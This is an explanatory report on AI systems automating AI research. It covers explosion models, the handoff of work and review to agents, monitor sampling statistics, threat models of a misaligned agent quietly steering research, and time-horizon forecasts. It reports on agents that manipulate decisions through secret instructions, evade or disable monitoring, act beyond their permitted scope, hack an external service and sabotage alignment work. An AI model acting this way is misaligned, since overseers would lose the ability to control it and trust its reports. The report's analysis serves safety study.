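Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies looked for algorithms that would work well on more chips because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but there is no evidence yet on how many such algorithms exist.

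*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress follows investment in computing. That assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so the model isn't independent evidence that one can't happen.

### Data

Better training data may account for much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge, a researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that it accounts for most of that progress. Some of these gains can't be repeated. Once a company has removed the junk from its web text, doing so again brings little. Post-training data is a more promising source of further gains, because AI systems can help build the training environments.

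A shortage of data hinders AI research less than it hinders most other work, because agents can test their own changes quickly. The feedback loop might therefore keep improving the skills that AI research needs while other skills fall behind.

### Tasks that resist automation

The simple equation assumes that AI does all the research. The economist Karthik Tadepalli drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He also objects to treating more researchers as equivalent to better ones. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right.

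His model has many research tasks, and AI can improve in two ways. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. Each limits what the other can achieve. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. Compared with what the human researchers could produce alone, the most that research output can rise is

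(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ now describes how well work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research output can rise about sixfold, and if it can do 90%, about 370-fold. The second figure is so high partly because people would concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks. If work on one task couldn't make up for another at all, the limit would be tenfold, as in Amdahl's law, a rule for how much a partial speed-up helps a whole process.

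Reaching these limits also requires efficiency, because a company that automates more tasks without making its software more efficient spreads the same chips over more work. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency, but not full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but their share can shrink fast enough for progress to accelerate.

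From recent data, he estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the ranges for each input, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80%.

That 49% is not really a forecast, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, and including it would probably lower the figure. The more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on how fast software becomes more efficient. An explosion occurred in none of the cases in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and companies could narrow the range by releasing their own figures.

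Chan and colleagues also cite a July 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which covers hardware research as well as software. It finds that fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody has good data yet on which tasks those will be.

### Training time

In the calculation that leads to a tenfold pace, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. No one expects this, and Ord examines what would prevent it.

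Ord argues that the usual equations treat feedback as continuous, when it comes in steps, because a company has to train a successor before the successor can do any research. He calls the time each step takes the generation time. In an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one because the AI researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. After four years, the speed is infinite. This happens only because the steps keep shrinking towards zero. If no step could take less than, say, a month, there would be a finite number of steps in any finite period, and the speed would stay finite no matter how large each improvement was.

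Frontier training runs can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, every doubling after the second takes less than three months. If each doubling needed a new three-month run, progress could never exceed 1.5 times today's pace. Companies can avoid this limit because one training run can bring several doublings, and engineers can keep improving a model through post-training without starting a new run. More efficient training also shortens the runs. How far these methods could reduce the generation time is unknown, and Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report it.

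Ord thinks an explosion would probably go through several phases. Growth would speed up as AI took over the research and generation times fell. Once generation times could fall no further, growth would settle into a steady exponential at a much higher rate, then level off later as the software approached some limit. A singularity, in the sense of infinite growth in finite time, therefore seems unlikely to him. But he doesn't find this reassuring, because a constant tenfold speed-up would still put a decade of progress into each year.

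### Too many researchers at once

A company also can't cut a three-month training run to three days just by having a million researchers. The economist Phil Trammell gives a similar example in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). No number of engineers joining a robot factory could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. Yet in the standard equation, progress can be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

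Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once, which better tools can raise. An accurate simulation of the factory would let many engineers test changes simultaneously, and software that coordinates teams of agents does something similar for AI research. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how quickly such tools improve.

| How quickly the tools improve | What happens after automation |
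|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | An explosion, as in the standard model |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Faster progress, possibly, but no continuing acceleration |

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything an earlier copy knew, so it needs no training period. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

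The closest thing to a direct test is a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors' work costs an estimated $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars, apparently because they had used up the easy ideas. The result comes from a single run, and it relates progress to spending rather than to the number of agents working together. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents stop helping.

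### How strong the feedback is now

Most of these estimates concern a future in which AI does all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(returns to research effort) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit of software progress) > 1

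They take the first to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 for each increase in software efficiency by a factor of about 2.7. The product exceeds 1 if each additional index point makes research at least 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude models then gained 16 points. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI made them four times as productive by spring 2026, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

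The survey figure is probably too high. The gain is about 6% per point with Kwa's estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive, and about 3% with Redwood Research's figure of 1.55. But the threshold depends on r. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the survey figure would just exceed it. With most combinations of these numbers, the feedback would not yet be self-sustaining.

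But an average over more than a year could hide a recent change. If productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four of those 16 points, the latest gain would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Repeating the calculation with each new model would be more informative than any single result.

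Even a result above the threshold would not be conclusive because, as Ord points out, returns measured over a limited range can't show whether growth will continue. For example, AI might quickly improve one part of training while another part stays the same, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI research can at most double its speed.

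Their calculation also holds the supply of chips fixed. In practice, better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This second feedback loop is slower, but it could ease the shortage of computing power that might stop the first.

### Why biology and engineering could lag behind

A large acceleration in AI research would speed up some other fields more than others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI helps a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. AI research does well on the first two because nearly all of it happens on computers. Biology has a more severe bottleneck because it depends on physical experiments.

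At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of AI progress would take five weeks. In that time, a laboratory whose experiments incubate for 20 hours, like most of Ginkgo's, could complete at most 42 rounds in sequence. Engineers face similar delays when they build a factory or test a part for wear. Ord gives the example of designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, which could take decades.

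The skills that help AI improve algorithms may not transfer to other work. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become extremely good at programming, mathematics and other work with quick, automatic checks while making slower progress at running clinical trials, where success takes years to measure.

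Fields where examples are hard to get might catch up suddenly, because a system that improves algorithms could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. But physical and legal delays would remain. AI might speed up vaccine design as much as virus design, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time.

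## How human oversight weakens as AI takes over research

An intelligence explosion would leave people less time to check what AI systems are doing, but oversight can weaken without one. It weakens whenever a company lets AI agents replace people in doing or checking work. Pistillo and colleagues call this "handoff" and divide it into three parts: the research, its review, and the decisions about it. Handoff is complete when AI agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work.

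A company can hand over the work, the review or the decisions in its research to AI without handing over the others. If it wants a better filter for its training data, the work is writing and testing the filter. The review is checking that the filter does its job and that the agent didn't do anything it shouldn't have while writing it. The decisions include choosing to work on filters and approving the new one for the next big training run. By late 2026, frontier companies had handed over a great deal of the work and much of the review, but few of the important decisions.

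### Work

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from more than 80% in May. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from 3.1 in mid-August. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from figures like these that the companies are close to handing off research completely.

That is probably too strong. Anthropic rates more than 90% of its AI research at AL3 or above, but at AL3 a person still directs the agent closely and joins the pieces together. Claude led only 26% of the work in August, and it was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. The rise has been very fast, though, since Claude led less than 1% in February. (Chan and colleagues date the starting figure to March.)

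IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's measurements, explains the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Anthropic therefore relies partly on Claude to measure how much of its work Claude does. If the rating model overestimated automation, the 26% could be too high, but that error would not easily explain such a large rise in six months if the model rated both periods the same way.

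An outside assessment also suggests that people still matter a great deal. METR studied Anthropic's research from August to October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI mainly helps researchers go faster. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

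### Review

No one could review everything that Anthropic's agents do, so the company uses AI monitors. One monitor checks actions before an agent carries them out. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor checks transcripts afterwards and flags those that need a closer look. Software filters and ranks the flagged transcripts, and people read the highest-ranked ones.

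| Stage | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| Agents produce them | 50 to 100 million (estimated) |
| The monitor flags them | About 100,000 |
| People read them | About 50 |

Anthropic has not published the total in the first row. Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the company's statement that the monitor flags one to two transcripts in every thousand:

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million

100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

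People read 50 transcripts out of 50 million to 100 million, which is between one in a million and one in two million. IT之家's figures for flagged transcripts and human review match those Anthropic reported in September. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. This figure covers only dedicated safety review, which they explain later but not in the summary. It excludes, for example, an engineer reading an agent's code before using it. The figure is good evidence that few people are looking for sabotage, but it doesn't mean that nobody reads the rest.

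OpenAI's figures are less precise. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's reporting that it escalates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' transcripts for review. This is a larger share than Anthropic's, but the companies may count transcripts differently.

Review takes time as well as attention. In one alert whose timing OpenAI has published, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. An agent can do a lot in that time. A large incident would also create a backlog. If people continued to read 50 flags a week, 5,000 flags would take them 100 weeks. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether that would be fast enough.

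Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once agents were producing more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Agents also help build the tests for new models and summarise the results, so a person reading a safety evaluation may be looking at one AI system's account of how another behaved.

### Decisions

Handoff has advanced least in decision-making. Senior staff at the frontier companies still choose the main research directions and approve steps that would be hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. The 26% figure is consistent with this, because at AL4 a person supervises the work and approves the result. The figure therefore doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing off decisions about safety and deployment, although Pistillo and colleagues interpret it that way. Their own account of who makes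 those decisions is more careful.

Agents make many smaller decisions, which can together set the direction of the research. Claude agents designed every experiment in the study of whether a weak model can supervise a strong one. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that agents now also delegate dozens of tasks to other agents. A person who approved the original request may never see the choices those other agents make.

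People can also keep the authority to decide while losing much of their influence over the outcome. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents advised people on research decisions. Each agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the agents changed fewer than 86% of the decisions. A company would still record every one of these choices as a human decision.

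It would help to know which decisions a company will never delegate to AI. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take over more research, but it has not yet said which ones.

### Amdahl's law

Companies have a strong incentive to keep going once they have automated most of a process. The reason is a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, when he was explaining why adding processors to a computer helps less than people expect. The parts of a job that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If people still do a share h of the work, and AI does the rest s times as fast as people did, then

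speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the second term in the brackets is zero and the whole job goes 10 times as fast. People now account for all the remaining time, so making the AI faster would not speed up the job, but halving people's share of the work from 10% to 5% would double the speed again, to 20 times the original.

Suppose a research project used to take people 100 days, and each part that AI takes over becomes instant.

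| Days of human work left | Speed-up so far | Gain from removing one more day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1% |
| 10 | 10× | 11% |
| 5 | 20× | 25% |
| 2 | 50× | 100% |

When humans do most of the work on a project, a manager gains almost nothing by dropping a one-day safety review. Once AI has taken over everything except two days of human work, one of which is the review, dropping it doubles the project's speed. The manager then has a much stronger reason to drop the review, even though it is as useful as before.

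Companies already notice the delay when AI agents wait for people. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without that wait, each session would finish in about a fifth of the time. Research as a whole would speed up by less, because a researcher can direct one agent while several others wait.

Amdahl's law gives much less reason to remove people from rare decisions, however. If a training run takes three months and a committee spends two days deciding whether to start it, removing the committee would save about 2% of the time. A company that wanted to keep people in charge could therefore let agents make thousands of small choices and still require human approval for large training runs and releases, with little delay. The delay would matter more if training runs became much shorter. Even then, approvals that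 people give hundreds of times a day would cause the most delay, and people are also most likely to give those without thinking.

### How a company could lose control of its research

Pistillo and colleagues argue that handoff could end with a misaligned AI system directing a company's research without anyone noticing. They don't think the danger depends on an intelligence explosion.

Pistillo and colleagues start from the fact that developers cannot verify that their agents are aligned. This is the best-supported part of their argument, since standard evaluations have missed even models that researchers deliberately misaligned. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), cites uncertainty about alignment as his reason that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But being unable to verify that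 an agent is safe is not itself evidence that it is dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues say there is a "significant chance" that a company will eventually hand its research to a misaligned agent, and do not quantify this chance.

A model that is misaligned only some of the time can still cause trouble. Anthropic writes that the risk depends partly on whether its models have dangerous goals, "including intermittent ones". If agents pursued such a goal in one transcript in 10,000, the platform in the table above would produce 5,000 to 10,000 of these transcripts a week. Most would probably do no lasting harm, because an agent can steer research over months only if its goal persists from one task to the next.

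People also see little of what agents do, and monitoring them may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. A monitor may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The institute has tracked the properties that make monitoring possible, such as whether the reasoning is informative, and found that many are weakening, some faster than it had expected. The report also cites incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test acted outside their permitted scope, including one in the institute's own testing.

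AI companies' monitoring of their models has gaps. OpenAI monitors its most capable models in most but not all settings, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring" on its systems. METR concluded in the spring of 2026 that the companies' internal agents plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", meaning copies of a model that run without the company's permission. Such small deployments would fall far short of controlling a research programme.

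Outsiders see even less than the staff do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually deep access to a frontier company. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could say where the redactions mattered, but readers still can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Even the people who saw all the evidence often found several plausible interpretations. Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have.

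The last and least certain step in the argument is that competition will push companies to hand over decisions too. Under Amdahl's law, human decisions increasingly limit the pace of research as AI speeds up the rest of the work. The potential reward adds to the pressure. Anthropic has written that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this will find it hard to wait two days for a committee if its rivals don't. This step is uncertain because it depends on what managers will choose. So far they have kept the largest decisions for themselves, and doing so causes little delay.

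If every step of this argument holds, a misaligned agent could do a lot of damage without openly breaking a rule. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that it could steer research towards models that are harder to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste computing power. It could also pass its faults on to its successors through the training data or the tests. Bad research decisions are harder to recognise than bad code. Good researchers often back ideas that fail, so a reviewer would struggle to tell sabotage from poor judgement.

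### What a small sample can catch

When people can read only 50 transcripts out of 100 million, the share they read matters less than how the monitor picks them. Suppose that 100 of the 100 million involve sabotage and that people read 50 transcripts each week. If they picked those 50 at random from all the transcripts, they would expect to find one case of sabotage in nearly 400 years. If the monitor flagged 100,000 transcripts, including 90 of the 100 that involve sabotage, and people read 50 of the flagged transcripts at random, they would expect to find one case about every five months. If the monitor also ranked the flagged transcripts perfectly and people read the top 50, all 50 would involve sabotage.

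Human review at Anthropic could therefore be close to either extreme. This depends on how well the monitor recognises sabotage and how well the software ranks the monitor's flags, and an agent that knows how to avoid the monitor could make both useless. Apollo Research has tested some of the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting faults into real agent transcripts and recording which faults they missed. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a similar test of the people who read the flags. Airports already test their X-ray screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto their screens.

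### When AI reviewers are better than people

Handing code review to AI can improve it. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that it would have caught about a third of them before they caused trouble. Skilled engineers had written the code, and the checks in use at the time had missed the bugs. Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how much of the engineers' time the reviewer wastes.

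Coding agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the company Unless, reports figures that Anthropic published alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Users approve 97% of these requests, and most of the commands are harmless. However, human review caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, while an automated check caught 89%.

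Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, people would let 864 through and the automated check would let 110 through. If people then reviewed those 110 and caught their usual 13.6%, they would stop only 15 more, and 95 would still get through. A company that replaced permission requests with the automated check alone would therefore be safer than one that relied on people.

This is a serious objection to treating every loss of human review as a loss of safety. It is strongest for ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files because it misunderstood a request, and weaker for sabotage, because an AI monitor may share the agent's blind spots or even cooperate with it. A person who catches only one dangerous command in seven can still be valuable if every copy of the model would overlook that command. People would catch more if they had fewer requests to read, which is a reason to ask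 them less often and about more important things.

### Who approves the big steps

People still authorise large training runs and releases, which is probably the best protection that remains. A misaligned agent that shapes hundreds of experiments still needs somebody to approve the resulting model, which gives people a chance to stop. They can also take their time, since a delay costs little compared with a training run.

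How well this works depends on what the approvers read. If agents ran the evaluations and wrote the summary, a committee that reads only the summary is relying on the agents' judgement, and the 86% result suggests people would often accept it. A committee could guard against this by choosing some of the raw results to read for itself and having staff repeat a few of the tests without those agents' help. That would be far too slow for every code change, but it is practical for a decision that comes up a few times a year.

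Chan and colleagues warn that, over the longer term, people who take little part in research may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems in it. An engineer who wrote training code for ten years can often tell when an explanation doesn't add up, but a replacement who spent those years approving code that agents wrote may not be able to. The committee's members might still be conscientious, but they would be less able to find good reasons to disagree with an agent.

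### Can AI do the safety research?

The most hopeful reply is that AI systems can work on safety as well as capabilities. If millions of automated researchers could make models more powerful, some of them could also find out how to align, monitor and interpret those models. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons an intelligence explosion might go better than they fear.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks automating alignment research is extremely important and has a real chance of success, but could fail in many ways. People might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. The AI systems might deliberately do poor work, or use the research to gain power. Or companies might run out of time because they didn't put in enough effort before capabilities advanced.

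Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research from conceptual alignment research. Empirical research resembles other experimental science. For example, a researcher might train a model to hide a goal and test whether a new method can detect it. Conceptual research includes questions that no experiment settles directly, such as whether an argument for a system's safety still holds when the system is much more capable than anything tested so far. Carlsmith expects empirical research to be easier to automate safely, and he hopes the results would then help people evaluate conceptual research.

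Marie Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and co-authors are less hopeful, as the title of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) shows. Pistillo and colleagues cite both works to support the claim that human review becomes less reliable as agents' tasks become more abstract.

Research is much easier to automate when the results are easy to check, as in mathematics. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The agents ran for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. Nobody had to read them to trust the result, because software could verify the proof. No such software exists to verify that a new model is safe to put in charge of the next one.

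Automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system tried to sabotage it. Suppose an agent has to estimate the chance that a misaligned model would pass a company's evaluations. It runs five tests, each of which misses a misaligned model 20% of the time. The agent assumes the tests fail independently, calculates that all five would miss the model about once in 3,000 times, and reports that the evaluations are very reliable. But if all five tests rely on the model's written reasoning, a misaligned model whose plans don't appear there could pass every one. The true chance of a miss could then be as high as one in five. A reviewer who checked each test separately could find nothing wrong, because the mistake lies in how the agent combined the results.

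People make this kind of mistake too, and they have not solved alignment either. A fair comparison for automated research is what human researchers could do in the same time, which may not be much if capabilities are advancing quickly. By that standard, it makes sense to automate as much of the empirical work as people can check. In the study of weak models supervising strong ones, the agents did far better than the human researchers on a problem where the designers already knew the right answers.

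Capabilities research has more problems with quick, clear feedback than safety research does. An agent's changes to training code can be scored for speed within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether an agent's argument for a model's safety was right. Automation is therefore likely to speed up capabilities research more than safety research unless companies give safety research more of their agents and computing power. Carlsmith's approach also requires people who can judge the early results well enough to build on them. If Chan and colleagues are right that expertise fades as people step back from research, it would be better to start while many of the people checking the work have done that kind of research themselves.

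## How soon AI could build its own successor

Forecasts of automated AI research range from early 2027 to well after 2028, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are predicting different events.

### Three milestones

Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in chemistry. If people choose that goal and AI agents build the datasets, run the experiments and fix the bugs, AI is doing most of the research tasks but not choosing the research. It would be choosing the research if it dropped chemistry because it predicted larger gains from a new training method. To build a successor with no human involved, AI would have to choose the research, carry it out, run the final tests and approve the result.

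A company could avoid full automation indefinitely by keeping a person in charge of approvals, so some forecasts are about what AI could do rather than what companies will let it do. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark tries to predict when a system could plausibly build its own successor without people. OpenAI has the more modest goal of building, by March 2028, an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

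The timing also depends on the successor's size. Clark expects a model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, but perhaps only as a demonstration with a small model. Frontier models are far more expensive and take many people to build.

### How METR measures time horizons

Many of these forecasts rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI system completes half the time. To measure it, METR has people with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

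P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The model may take much less time than a person, or more.

Clark puts the best horizons at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The 27-hour result is closer to three and a half working days than to the week of work some news reports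 described. Companies may have stronger unreleased models.

#### How reliable are the numbers?

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so METR often estimates the times instead. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. The human times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

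Errors in the estimated human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the November result anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, so the doubling time stays the same.

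Horizons may be growing faster than METR reports. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished them sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, and the long tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, since much of it fell within the easier range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with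 each doubling of task length, so the finding doesn't account for the more recent growth.

### When could AI do a month of work?

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the November horizon. That is 2.6 doublings away:

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6

Models would reach that task length in a little over nine months at 3.6 months per doubling, or in about 18 months at the older pace of seven months per doubling. The same calculation gives dates for other task lengths.

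| Length of task | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| A month (167 hours) | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Three months (500 hours) | February 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Summer 2030 |

If METR's 27-hour figure is off by a factor of 2.3, the dates in the middle column move by about four months. The choice of doubling time affects the dates more, especially for long tasks.

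Chan and colleagues made a similar extrapolation, which they call tentative. Using a doubling time of about three months, they concluded that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months. With METR's slightly longer doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would still reach about six months of work by then, but with the seven-month doubling time it would reach only about one month.

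Short extrapolations like these have a mixed record. Early in 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explained that she had come to think this was too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about five. According to Clark, she then thought 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable. METR's 27 hours is much closer to her original guess, although METR had made the tasks harder in the meantime.

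### Why this is not a research programme

A model with a horizon of one month would still fail half of all month-long tasks. If a project consisted of five such tasks, each dependent on the one before, the model would complete all five about 3% of the time. If software can check each result, the model can retry the tasks it fails. With up to four independent attempts at each task, its chance of completing the project rises to 72%. Without a reliable check, extra attempts help much less, because the model has no reliable way to identify a successful one.

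METR's main tasks have checkable answers, but many research decisions don't, so METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

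Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. The three measures on which progress had sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models against automatic checks. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Agents could do most research tasks while people supplied the judgement, but the agents would need good judgement of their own to decide what the next model should be.

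### What the forecasters expect

#### Jack Clark

In spring 2026, Clark estimated a 30% chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2027, and a chance of 60% or more by the end of 2028. He based these estimates on public evidence, including several tests of skills that AI researchers use.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, spring 2026 |
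| Reproducing published research (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Entering machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |

Clark acknowledges that such tests measure engineering better than they measure research, but argues that AI research is mostly engineering and that ideas as important as the transformer are rare. AI could therefore improve itself without brilliant ideas, though more slowly than with them.

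This is a good argument that AI can do most of the work, but weaker support for a 60% chance of needing no humans, because even a few remaining human decisions would make that forecast wrong. Clark thinks models may also become creative enough to replace researchers, though he considers the evidence preliminary.

#### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set two goals in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying it was plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

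OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. This is some evidence that the company can predict its progress a year ahead, but OpenAI wrote the definition of an intern and measured its own system against it. The definition allows human direction, and the agents still often needed help with longer tasks, so they might be useful as assistants but could not be left to run research on their own.

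OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the second goal. Meeting it would not mean that AI could build a successor alone, since the researcher would still work under supervision. The company also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and would slow down or stop if it found the risk unacceptable. It had already paused some training for two weeks that summer after its agents hacked into Hugging Face.

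#### The AI Futures Project

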